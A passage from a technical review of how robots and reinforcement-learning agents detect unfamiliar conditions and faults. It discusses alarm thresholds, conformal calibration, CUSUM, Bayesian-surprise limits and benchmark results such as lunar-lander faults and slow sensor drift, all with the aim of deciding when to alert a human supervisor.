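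Designers could instead pool the scores from every step of every normal run and choose a threshold that only 0.1% of steps exceed. That sounds strict, but an agent may take many steps in a run. If a run has 1,000 steps and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Keeping the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run would require a rate of about 0.005% per step, or one step in 20,000. But neighboring steps tend to have similar scores, so false alarms cluster and affect fewer runs than this calculation implies. It is hard to predict how many fewer, which is a good reason to calibrate the threshold on whole runs.

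*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold using errors on single steps. Several models are trained to reconstruct the state an agent reaches after each step, and their errors on normal steps are pooled to calibrate the threshold. A new step counts as out-of-distribution if every model's error exceeds the threshold. With a single model and a confidence level of 95%, about 5% of normal steps would exceed it, or 10 in a run of 200 steps. That many false alarms may be acceptable for labeling unusual steps in a log, but not for calling a person each time. Calibrating on normal steps can limit false alarms but not missed detections, so it doesn't guarantee detection as the paper's title suggests.

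Designers still have to convert a false alarm rate per run into calls per day to see whether a supervisor has time to answer them. A robot that makes 400 normal grasps a day with a 5% false alarm rate will call unnecessarily about 20 times a day. A robot that patrols continuously has no natural runs, so its designers have to pick a unit, such as an hour, and calibrate the threshold on hours of normal operation.

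### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant alarm threshold has to be above the surprise score at the least predictable moment of a normal run, so it may miss problems at more predictable moments. The threshold can instead vary with the usual score at each point in the task. If a warehouse robot's score is usually near 2 while it drives and near 6 while it closes its gripper, a threshold 2 points above the usual score would be about 4 during driving and 8 during the grasp.

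Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a system called FAIL-Detect that uses thresholds of this kind. They divide the normal runs into two groups. The average score of one group at each time step, μₜ, gives the usual pattern. For each run in the other group, they find the largest amount by which its score rises above that pattern at any step. They then set the margin, h, at the 95th percentile of these amounts:

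thresholdₜ = μₜ + h × sₜ

The scaling factor, sₜ, can widen the margin at moments when normal runs vary more. Each excess is then measured in units of sₜ. Each run contributes only its largest excess, so the intended false alarm rate of 5% still applies to whole runs.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a rod, and on a real two-armed robot folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They had hundreds of normal runs for calibration with one type of simulated policy, but at most about 30 for each real task. When they picked the best surprise score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy would probably be somewhat lower for a designer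 who has to choose the score beforehand.

They also compared constant and changing thresholds using a score called STAC, which measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree. They tested each of the four simulated tasks with and without a bumped camera, and the changing threshold gave earlier alarms in all eight conditions. For the nut task with an undisturbed camera, the average alarm came at step 119 instead of step 352. Successful runs took only 151 steps on average, so an alarm at step 352 would be of little use. The effect on accuracy, weighted toward catching failures when failures were rare, was less consistent, with improvements in five conditions and declines in three.

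However, a threshold that changes over time works only if each run keeps to roughly the same timetable. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a robot may work faster or slower when conditions change. If the warehouse robot waits ten seconds for a forklift, it may close its gripper after the threshold has dropped to the level for driving, and set off a false alarm. Designers could avoid this by tying the threshold to the phase of the task instead of the clock, if the robot can reliably identify the phase.

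New tasks are a problem for either kind of threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses changing thresholds to monitor robots on unseen tasks, but notes that its guarantee requires exchangeable runs, and no runs of an unseen task are available for calibration.

### Requiring two signals to agree

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require two different signals to cross their thresholds. Römer and colleagues' system, FIPER, does this with the two scores described earlier, which are random network distillation for the observation and entropy for the proposed actions. It requires both because an unfamiliar observation or scattered actions can be harmless on their own.

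Requiring both signals preserves the false alarm guarantee. The combined alarm can't go off more often than either signal alone, so if each has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the combination does too. If either signal alone could trigger the alarm, the rates could add up to 10%, and designers would have to calibrate each signal at 2.5% to keep the total at or below 5%.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks involving blocks and two real ones (shaping a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They calibrated it on 50 normal runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, then tested it on 1,500 simulated runs and 40 real ones. The table shows their results, averaged over the five tasks and over intended false alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

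| Signals needed for an alarm | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Constant, set per run | 59% | 13% |
| Both | Changing, set per run | 72% | 16% |
| Both | Changing, set per step | 91% | 35% |
| Either | Constant, set per run | 93% | 57% |
| Either | Changing, set per run | 98% | 82% |
| Either | Changing, set per step | 100% | 95% |

Thresholds set per step caught the most failures but flagged many more successful runs. Römer and colleagues used these thresholds for FIPER's main results because they scored best on a measure that rewards early detection, though they come with no guarantee about false alarms. The researchers chose the threshold type and the length of the scoring window by comparing results on the test tasks, so performance on a new task could be worse.

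Even the thresholds with a guarantee flagged 13% to 16% of successful runs, more than the intended 1% to 10%. One likely reason is that most test runs used changed conditions, such as different block sizes, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also trained the random network distillation model on the same runs they used for calibration, though they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs. A model tends to make smaller errors on its own training data, so the resulting threshold may be too low for new runs. Also, 10 normal runs are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

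Whether to require both signals or accept either one depends on how much harm a missed failure could do. An alarm that requires both will miss a robot that confidently reaches for the wrong box under unfamiliar lighting, because only the observation is unusual. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either signal when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

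Some problems produce only small errors. On a slightly slippery floor, every box might slide a little farther than predicted, but no single slide would set off an alarm. FIPER partly addresses this by adding up each score over a window of recent steps. An older method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, traces CUSUM to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page.

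At each step, the designers first convert the prediction error into a standardized error, zₜ, which is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the normal average. They then update the total, Sₜ:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a threshold, h. Subtracting the constant k, called the slack, at every step keeps ordinary errors from building up. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long quiet period from pushing the total so low that it hides a later problem.

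In the example below, k is 0.5 and h is 5. The floor becomes slippery at step 2. An alarm that compared each error separately with a threshold of 3 would never go off, but the CUSUM total crosses 5 at step 6.

| Step | Standardized error, zₜ | Error minus slack | Total, Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
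| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

Raising h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The next table shows approximate averages for k = 0.5, assuming that normal errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the problem raises the average error by 1.5 standard deviations.

| Alarm rule | Steps between false alarms | Steps to detect the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One-step threshold of 3 | 740 | 15 |
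| CUSUM, h = 4 | 340 | 5 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 940 | 6 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 19,000 | 9 |

For this kind of problem, CUSUM with h = 5 gives fewer false alarms than the one-step threshold and detects the change in less than half the time. Raising h from 5 to 8 adds about three steps of delay and makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. Whether that delay matters depends on the task. For example, a robot pouring a chemical could spill a lot in three steps.

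A larger slack k also prevents more false alarms, but a problem that raises the average error by less than k will usually go unnoticed because the total tends to fall back to zero.

*OOD-RL-Bench* notes that CUSUM is less suited to brief problems. With k = 0.5 and h = 8, if the running total is zero, a single error has to exceed 8.5 standard deviations to set off the alarm. CUSUM would therefore miss a collision that produced one error of 6 standard deviations, while a one-step threshold of 3 would catch it. Designers can run both alarms if they divide the acceptable false alarm rate between the two.

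Real errors are rarely independent or bell-shaped, so the figures in the table are only a starting point. Conformal calibration can set h without those assumptions. The designers apply CUSUM to each normal run, record the highest total for each, and rank these totals as before.

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, applied CUSUM to a simulated walking robot that was still learning. Yang measured error as the Bayesian surprise that the world model computes during training. This error changed as the robot learned, so a fixed average would have gone out of date. Yang therefore compared each new error with the average and standard deviation of about 100 recent ones, recorded once every 100 simulation frames. In three runs with k = 0.5 and h = 8, the alarm went off 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no earlier false alarms.

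Three runs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, and Yang lists calibrating to a target rate as future work. The moving average can also hide gradual problems that need a person's attention. If a gripper wears out slowly, the average adjusts to its errors, and the total may never rise. Comparing errors with a second, fixed average from when the gripper was new would help catch this.

Classical CUSUM requires knowing how errors will be distributed after the change, which designers do not know if they have no examples of failure. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that when this distribution was unknown, the average delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps and AUROC fell from 0.95 to about 0.90. The false alarm rate stayed stable, as expected, since false alarms depend only on how the system behaves under normal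 conditions.

### Calibrating for changed conditions

If designers expect conditions to change, they can include some of the changes in the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues tried recording successful runs in each changed setting, because thresholds from familiar scenes could raise too many false alarms there, but this requires new data for every setting. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, instead vary the original conditions in advance by adding distracting objects to the scene, rewording the robot's instructions, or both, and then run the robot again.

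SAFECAST builds on SAFE, a failure detector for robots that take camera images and written instructions. SAFE trains a small network, using examples labeled as successes or failures, to estimate the risk of failure from the robot policy's internal state rather than from prediction error. It therefore needs failure data, which conformal calibration alone does not. Rajaprakash and colleagues added the varied runs to the network's training data, the calibration data, or both.

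The experiments covered two robot policies in simulation and two on a real robot arm, under changes such as clutter, new objects and different lighting. The table shows the F1 score with α set to 5%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Policy | SAFE | Varied runs in calibration only | Varied runs in training only | Varied runs in both |
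|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulated | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| π₀, real | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| π₀-FAST, real | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Adding varied runs to the calibration data alone lowered F1 slightly for all four policies, probably because successful runs in cluttered scenes have higher risk scores, which raise the threshold and make the detector miss more failures. Adding varied runs to the training data helped in every case, presumably because the network learned to tell harmless clutter from real trouble. Calibration with varied runs looks better in the averages Rajaprakash and colleagues emphasize, but those cover values of α from 10% to 90%, most of which are far higher than a supervisor would tolerate.

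On the real arm, a detector that flagged every run as a failure would get an F1 of 0.73 for π₀ and 0.77 for π₀-FAST, at least as high as any result in the table for those policies. F1 doesn't count the successful runs a detector correctly leaves unflagged, so when failures are common it favors detectors that raise many alarms. Separate detection and false-alarm rates would be more informative for deciding when to call a person.

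Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating on varied runs does not restore the conformal guarantee. If a third of the calibration runs contain clutter but the real warehouse is always cluttered, the calibration runs and the warehouse runs are still not exchangeable. Adding more kinds of variation does not reliably help either. When the researchers also included runs with other changes, such as different lighting and table textures, detection was generally worse than with only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

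## How well surprise detects changed environments in tests

Researchers test what a calibrated alarm catches by deliberately causing problems, usually in simulation. They train an agent and a world model in one environment until the agent performs well, then stop training. In later runs, they change the environment at a known step without warning, for example by making a floor slippery or the cars in a video game invisible.

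The results usually include three measures. The false alarm rate is how often the detector raises an alarm in runs with no change, and the detection delay is the number of steps between a change and the alarm. AUROC measures how well the surprise score separates changed conditions from normal ones across all thresholds. Each can mislead on its own. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at every step has no delay, and a score that rises after every change can have a high AUROC even if it never reaches the threshold set for the alarm.

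Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early benchmark for detecting changed environments, with four sensor faults and four changes to the physics in each of seven simulated tasks. Their detector, RIQN, predicts a range of values for each sensor reading and adds up its errors with CUSUM. Averaged across four versions of the detector, AUROC ranged by task from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed physics. False alarms occurred on roughly 10% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern considered too many for practical use. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a newer prediction-error detector, PEDM, on noise that kept its strength but became correlated over time, as when a smudge on a lens distorts every frame similarly. PEDM did little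 better than guessing on most of these tests. On severe, sudden changes to a pole-balancing task, its AUROC was at least 0.90 and it raised the alarm within three steps on average.

### A threshold that needs no tuning

Zollicoffer and colleagues object to choosing a threshold by hand, because that requires some idea of how large the changes will be. Their alarm compares Bayesian surprise, the KL divergence described earlier, with a limit that the same world model calculates at every step. The alarm stays silent as long as

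KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ] ≤ KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀) ] − KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x) ]

Here z is the latent state, h is the history, x is the new image, and h₀ is an empty history. The left-hand side measures how much the image adds to an estimate that already uses the history, and the right-hand side measures how much it adds to an estimate that uses no history. An alarm therefore goes off when the image adds more to the estimate with history than to the one without.

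The table below adds this limit to the earlier example of the robot reaching for a box. Each percentage is an illustrative figure for the chance that the box is in the gripper.

| | Successful grasp | Failed grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from history and image | 99% | 1% |
| Estimate from history only | 95% | 95% |
| Estimate from image only | 90% | 10% |
| Estimate from neither | 50% | 50% |
| Left-hand side | 0.02 | 2.9 |
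| Right-hand side | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Alarm | No | Yes |

Only the failed grasp raises the left-hand side above the limit.

The limit can also fall, and it becomes negative if the image alone leads the model further from its full estimate than having no information would. A negative limit always sets off the alarm, because a KL divergence is never negative.

Training should make the inequality hold in a familiar world. The world model learns to predict the next latent state from the history alone, which directly reduces the left-hand side. The right-hand side stays above zero because the image is still useful to a model without a history. When Zollicoffer and colleagues plotted both sides during training in a small grid world, the inequality failed for every image at first, but surprise, the left-hand side, soon settled below the right-hand side.

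The paper describes the inequality as a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee. KL divergence is not a true distance, so the inequality can fail even when nothing has changed. The inequality also gives designers no way to choose a false alarm rate. A team that wanted fewer alarms would have to add a margin and calibrate it on normal runs.

### Results in games and simulated robots

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the alarm on 41 changes. Five were in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Twelve were in four Atari games, and 24 were in the DeepMind Control suite, where the agent controls simulated bodies such as a walker or a four-legged robot. The agents worked from images in all the control tasks.

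In unchanged environments, the false alarm rate was at most about 1%. RIQN's rate averaged 27.5% in the control tasks and 30.8% in the Atari games, even with settings tuned for each environment. These rates are probably per step, so even 1% would mean about five false alarms in a 500-step run.

The AUROC figures are for Bayesian surprise without the limit, so they measure how informative the score is but not how well the alarm works. AUROC was at least 0.9 for 26 of the 41 changes: 4 of 5 in MiniGrid, 10 of 12 in Atari and 12 of 24 in the control tasks. The table lists some of the changes, with the delay of the full alarm in the last column.

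| Task and change | AUROC, Bayesian surprise | AUROC, RIQN | Average delay of the alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | At least 0.99 | 0.938 | 0.01 or less |
| Freeway: cars turn black | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 | 0.01 or less |
| Walker: thighs become much longer | At least 0.99 | 0.715 | 0.01 or less |
| Boxing: one of the agent's arms stops working | 0.708 | 0.505 | 52.6 |
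| Walker: weak noise in the images | 0.573 | 0.883 | 17.6 |
| Quadruped: small increase in joint damping | 0.512 | 0.426 | 89.8 |
| Quadruped: larger increase in joint damping | 0.507 | 0.489 | 112.9 |

Changes that were obvious in the images were easiest to detect. AUROC was above 0.9 for strong image noise in all four control tasks. But it reached 0.9 for only two of the eight changes to friction or joint damping (resistance to movement), probably because such changes show up only in how the body moves. Doubling the quadruped's extra damping didn't improve detection. AUROC doesn't measure whether the damping made the quadruped run worse, so it's unclear how much these misses matter. RIQN was better at detecting weak noise in all four tasks, though its false alarm rate would make it hard to use.

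Detection also depends on the world model. Replacing the original model with a transformer-based one lowered AUROC for the three Freeway changes from at least 0.985 to between 0.68 and 0.88. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 1%.

A high AUROC in these tests means that the score detected a change, whether or not the change was bad. In Freeway, the AUROC was at least 0.99 both for invisible cars, which make the game more dangerous, and for black cars, which are still visible. It was also at least 0.99 for unlimited oxygen in SeaQuest, a submarine game, although that change makes the agent's task easier. A supervisor would want to hear about the invisible cars first, but the AUROC figures give no reason to expect the score to distinguish them from the other changes.

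Some tests compare surprise at important and harmless changes. *LeWorldModel* (2026) measured surprise in three simulated tasks when an object suddenly jumped to another place, which no action could cause, and when an object only changed color. The jumps consistently raised surprise. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) repeated the comparison with 100 pairs of events per task. LeWorldModel's prediction error after a jump was 2.5 times its error after a color change in one task, but only 1.3 times in another. For a model trained to distinguish the effects of different actions, these ratios were 3.4 and 7.5. Training can therefore reduce how much surprise depends on appearance rather than on events.

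Surprise can also help an agent choose which sensors to use. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, found that Bayesian surprise rose with the strength of sensor noise in simulated driving and navigation. When surprise is high, their agent uses the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise. This helped it keep working when some sensors failed. But the same rule could make a car ignore a working camera that shows a real but unexpected obstacle, which is a reason to tell a person when the agent discards a sensor.

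### The fake-goal test

Surprise can also flag the wrong events if an agent's experience is too narrow. In the MiniGrid task, the agent always started to the left of a door and went through it to a goal on the right. Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal after training and counted only the agent's interactions with the disabled goal as new. The alarm's accuracy was 0.49.

The surprise alarm often first went off when the agent saw the open door from the far side. The door had not changed, but the agent had never needed to look back at it during training. The researchers then trained an agent from both sides of the door, and accuracy rose to 0.91.

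The alarm at the door correctly flagged a view that was unfamiliar to the agent, but it would have distracted a supervisor trying to find out what had changed. Similarly, a warehouse robot that always enters an aisle from the north could call its supervisor the first time a blocked route makes it enter from the south.

Calibrating the threshold on normal runs might not prevent this, because the robot would follow its usual route in those runs too. Designers can train the robot on unusual routes, but only on ones they think of. The higher accuracy came from knowing which view had caused the problem, and Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that real novelties can't be anticipated this way.

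### Nine faults in a simulated lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent receives eight numbers, including its position, speed and tilt. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs with each fault. In each test run, the fault began at step 166 of 500.

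Some earlier tests measured AUROC by comparing the steps after a change with the steps before it in the same run, which favors any detector whose score rises over a run even when nothing changes. One detector, which measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.81 at separating late steps from early ones in runs where nothing had changed. *OOD-RL-Bench* instead compares each step of a faulty run with the same step of a matching run without the fault, which lowered that detector's average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. Danesh and Fern, and Nasvytis and colleagues, also compared steps before and after the change, so their figures may be too high.

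The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. "Prediction error" is PEDM, which samples many predictions from an ensemble of models and uses the smallest error, so an outcome scores high only if none of the predictions were close. "Recent patterns" uses statistics such as averages and slopes over a short window, and "rarity" measures how uncommon the current readings are in normal runs. False alarms are the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the steps after the fault began.

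| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Recent patterns | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Some readings drop to zero | Recent patterns | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recent patterns | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings jump to a new range (regime switch) | Rarity | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Engine command gets stuck | Rarity | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
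| All movement scaled up | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movement gradually scaled up | Prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movement scaled up only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The regime switch and most sensor faults were easy to detect. Late readings were much harder to detect because each one is an ordinary reading, up to 10 steps old, and they arrive in the usual order. Only their mismatch with the agent's actions reveals the fault. The researchers added this delay to recordings of normal flights, so the agent never reacted to it. In a real flight, an agent steering by old readings might overcorrect and wobble, which could be easier to detect.

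The AUROC for the main-engine fault is low partly because the benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as faulty, including steps when the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. A detector that responded only when the engine fired would therefore score lower. But PEDM's alarm also gave no useful warning, since its average delay was 334 steps, the maximum possible.

PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. Its threshold was the highest score from any held-out normal step, and most faults raised the score without reaching that level. The recent-patterns detector had a slightly lower average AUROC, 0.839, but an average delay of only 49 steps. When all movement was scaled up, it raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297, with an AUROC of 0.899. Choosing a detector by AUROC alone would therefore favor PEDM, even though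 its alarm usually came too late.

A short detection delay can also be misleading. The recent-patterns detector raised an alarm 73 steps after readings began to arrive late, but its scores were hardly higher than without the fault (AUROC 0.533), so the alarm was probably a coincidence.

Smaller changes are also harder to detect. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 came from a lander whose position, speed and tilt changed 2.2 times as much as normal at each step. When they changed 1.15 times as much, AUROC fell to 0.608, and catching 95% of the faulty steps would have required alarms on 70% of the normal ones.

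Two methods from earlier sections did worse than PEDM. Disagreement among models had an average AUROC of 0.720, which fits Khan and Šiljak's finding that models can agree and all be wrong about changed physics. CUSUM averaged 0.495, no better than guessing, but it keeps a running total of another score and could still work with a better one. All these results come from one game and one trained agent, and the detectors could rank differently elsewhere.

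### Detecting changes without a world model

The best detectors for several of the lander's faults made no predictions. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) took this idea further with a detector that calculates only two statistics for each sensor reading: the average over the last 10 steps and how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. A standard outlier-detection method then scores how unusual they are compared with those from training.

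The DEEDEE paper used the same kind of time-correlated noise on which PEDM had failed in earlier tests. When the noise affected the agent's readings, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 11 of 12 tests. The paper's text gives the count as 12, but its table includes one test in which DEEDEE scored 0.82 and PEDM scored 0.87. When the noise affected the actual state of the simulation, DEEDEE scored higher in all 12 tests. It also trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM.

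PEDM was much better than DEEDEE at detecting severe changes to the physics of a simulated robot arm. On four of the five changes, including an added force on the arm, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. DEEDEE did better on minor versions of four of the five changes.

This is probably because PEDM examines one step at a time. A large force makes the next position very different from the prediction, but correlated noise makes each step only slightly wrong, and the pattern is visible only over several steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of detector. A warehouse robot could use simple statistics to detect a failing camera or scale, and prediction error to detect loads and floors that respond to it in unexpected ways.

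### From simulated changes to real ones

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where normal runs match the training data more closely than they do on real machines. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) tested the same idea in simulation and on a real quadcopter. Its world model predicts the next 16 steps, and the score is the average difference between these predictions and what happens.

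The quadcopter flew around the corners of a one-meter square. In simulation, its error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force pushed the quadcopter off course, then rose above 0.5. In the real flight, the researchers hit the quadcopter with a broomstick. The error again rose clearly, but it had been larger and more variable before the hit, partly because the real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one. In both flights, the quadcopter regained its balance without help and the error returned to its earlier level. The experiment shows that surprise can detect a real disturbance, but with only one flight of each kind, it doesn't show how often surprise would do so.

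Their simulated robot arm shows how normal variation in error can make a fault hard to detect. The arm had to pick up a ball and hold it in place. The error reached about 1.5 while the arm found and lifted the ball, then fell to about 0.4 while it held it. When the researchers made the elbow turn three times as far for the same command, the error rose to about 1.0. A constant threshold set above the earlier peak would miss this rise, but a threshold set for each phase of the task could catch it, because 1.0 is more than double the usual level for holding the ball.

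Domberg and Schildbach also found that some changes often showed up in individual readings but did not raise the average error above the noise. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) raises a similar concern about video models, where averaging over a large area or a long period can hide a brief, local event.

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) trained an agent to drive in simulation and then moved it to a physical one-tenth-scale model car. Prediction error surged immediately, before the car's performance dropped. The car drove jerkily, went too close to the walls and eventually crashed. Surprise gave a useful early warning, but the change affected almost everything about how the car behaved.

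After the agent had retrained on the real car, the researchers put socks on the rear wheels to make them slip. The car sometimes spun out in corners, and its reward, which measured speed and penalized collisions, fell by about 20%. The prediction error for how fast the car was turning rose sharply, but the average error across all readings barely changed. A separate alarm on each reading would have been more likely to catch the problem, but would also have raised more false alarms.

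Both studies assume that the agent is unprepared for situations its world model predicts badly, because the agent and the model learned from the same data. However, the socks show that a low average error does not mean the car can cope. Designers also cannot count on a surprised agent being undecided about its next action, because Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between surprise and indecision in their simulations.

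Researchers also choose simulated changes in ways that make them differ from real ones. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested permanent changes, most of which began suddenly. Danesh and Fern left out changes that made the agent fail almost immediately, because those are trivial to detect and leave no time for a warning. Both choices make sense for comparing detectors, but a warehouse will also have brief faults, several faults at once and faults that come and go. A high AUROC on simulated changes is therefore more useful for choosing which detector to try first than for predicting how many real problems that detector will catch.

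A team can estimate that second figure better by causing mild versions of real faults on its own machines. It could put smooth tape on a gripper, cover part of a camera or load a box with sand, then count how many of these runs set off the alarm before the robot drops something.

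## What prediction error misses and what it wrongly flags

Most of the faults in these tests begin suddenly, but many real faults build up slowly. As dust collects on a camera or a scale loses its calibration, each new reading looks much like the last. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) measures how fast sensor readings have to drift to set off a surprise alarm.

### Slow drift

Hong used four simulated robots that had learned to move: Hopper (one leg), HalfCheetah and Walker2d (two legs each), and Ant (four legs). For each robot, Hong trained a simple neural network to predict the next readings from the current readings and the action. The surprise score was the squared prediction error.

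Each test run was up to 1,000 steps long, and the readings were accurate for the first 300. After that, Hong added a growing offset to the velocity readings:

offset after t steps of drift = ε × t

With ε = 0.001, for example, the offset is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.7 at the end of the run. Hong tested 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of settings.

Three kinds of detector monitored the error. The "Doubt Index" smooths the error and goes off when it stays several standard deviations above its pre-drift level. A variance detector measures how much the error fluctuates over 50 steps. A percentile detector detects unsmoothed errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of pre-drift errors.

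For every robot and detector, the detection rate rose steeply from about 0% to about 100% as ε increased. The table shows the values of ε at which this rise occurred for different settings of the Doubt Index.

| Robot | Usual prediction error | Drift rate at the boundary, ε |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
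| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 |

Drift below the boundary may still cause harm or be detected later, because the offset keeps growing. In a run ten times as long, a drift one-tenth as fast would reach the same size. It is therefore better to treat the boundary as the offset that can build up before the drift is detected. For HalfCheetah with the least sensitive setting, that was about 2.8 (0.004 × 700 steps).

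Slow drift is hard to detect partly because the model predicts each reading from the one before, and both contain nearly the same offset. Suppose a warehouse scale has drifted and now reads 2 kilograms too high. When the robot adds a 5-kilogram box, the reading still rises by 5 kilograms, as predicted. The offset produces a prediction error only if it leads the model to predict a change other than 5 kilograms.

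The alarm can be poor at detecting drift even when the world model's usual prediction error is low. Of the four robots, Hopper had the most accurate world model but needed the fastest drift to set off the alarm.

Larger world models did not move the boundary either. Hong trained networks of three sizes for each robot. HalfCheetah's usual error fell from 0.254 with the smallest network to 0.145 with the largest, but detection rates hardly changed. Hong attributes this to the Doubt Index measuring errors in standard deviations. Suppose a small model's error is normally 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and drift raises the error to 0.40, 3 standard deviations above normal. If a larger model reduces all three figures by 40%, to 0.15, 0.03 and 0.24, the error under drift is still 3 standard deviations above normal.

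This explanation works only if the error caused by drift shrinks along with the usual error. If drift still added 0.15 with the larger model, the error would be 5 standard deviations above normal, and a slower drift would set off the alarm. Hong assumes the two shrink together, but the unchanged boundary is the only evidence for it.

Walker2d had a different problem, false alarms. Depending on the settings, 12% to 44% of its runs set off the alarm even at the slowest drift, which was close to no drift. After Hong subtracts these false alarms statistically, all the settings give a boundary near 0.002. This correction helps locate the boundary, but a supervisor would still receive the false alarms. At a drift rate of 0.003, the settings that detected more drift also gave more false alarms, and none did much better than chance.

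Hong also reports that CUSUM gave false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, and concludes that CUSUM is unsuited to prediction error. That conclusion is probably too strong. Calibrating the CUSUM threshold on whole normal runs, as Nasvytis and colleagues did, should limit false alarms here too, though it might slow detection.

The world model was deliberately simple and predicted only one step ahead from numerical readings. A model that works from images or predicts many steps ahead could differ in what it misses and what it wrongly flags.

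Adding a detector that doesn't rely on prediction can help with slow changes. When *OOD-RL-Bench* gradually scaled up the lunar lander's movement, the prediction-error alarm came too late to be useful. The detector based on recent patterns took 81 steps on average, though its AUROC was somewhat lower, at 0.799. For a drifting sensor, a regular check against a known reference may be simpler still. For example, a robot can detect an inaccurate scale without a world model by weighing the same 10-kilogram block every morning.

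### Oscillating drift

Some offsets come and go. A scale might read too heavy in the afternoon heat and too light at night. Hong imitated this with an offset that swings between +ε and −ε every 100 steps:

offset after t steps of drift = ε × sin(2πt / 100)

Hong reports that no detector caught this drift on any robot, even at the largest ε of 0.5. Hong concludes that the prediction error contains no information about such drift, so no detector that monitors only that error could find it.

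Hong attributes this to positive and negative offsets cancelling over each cycle. But the score is squared error, so errors of +2 and −2 both count as 4 instead of averaging to zero. The percentile detector also needs only five steps, so it should react to large errors long before a 100-step cycle ends.

Hong also suggests that the world model absorbs the oscillation as normal variation. To do that, the model would have to learn from the drifting readings, but Hong describes no training after the drift begins.

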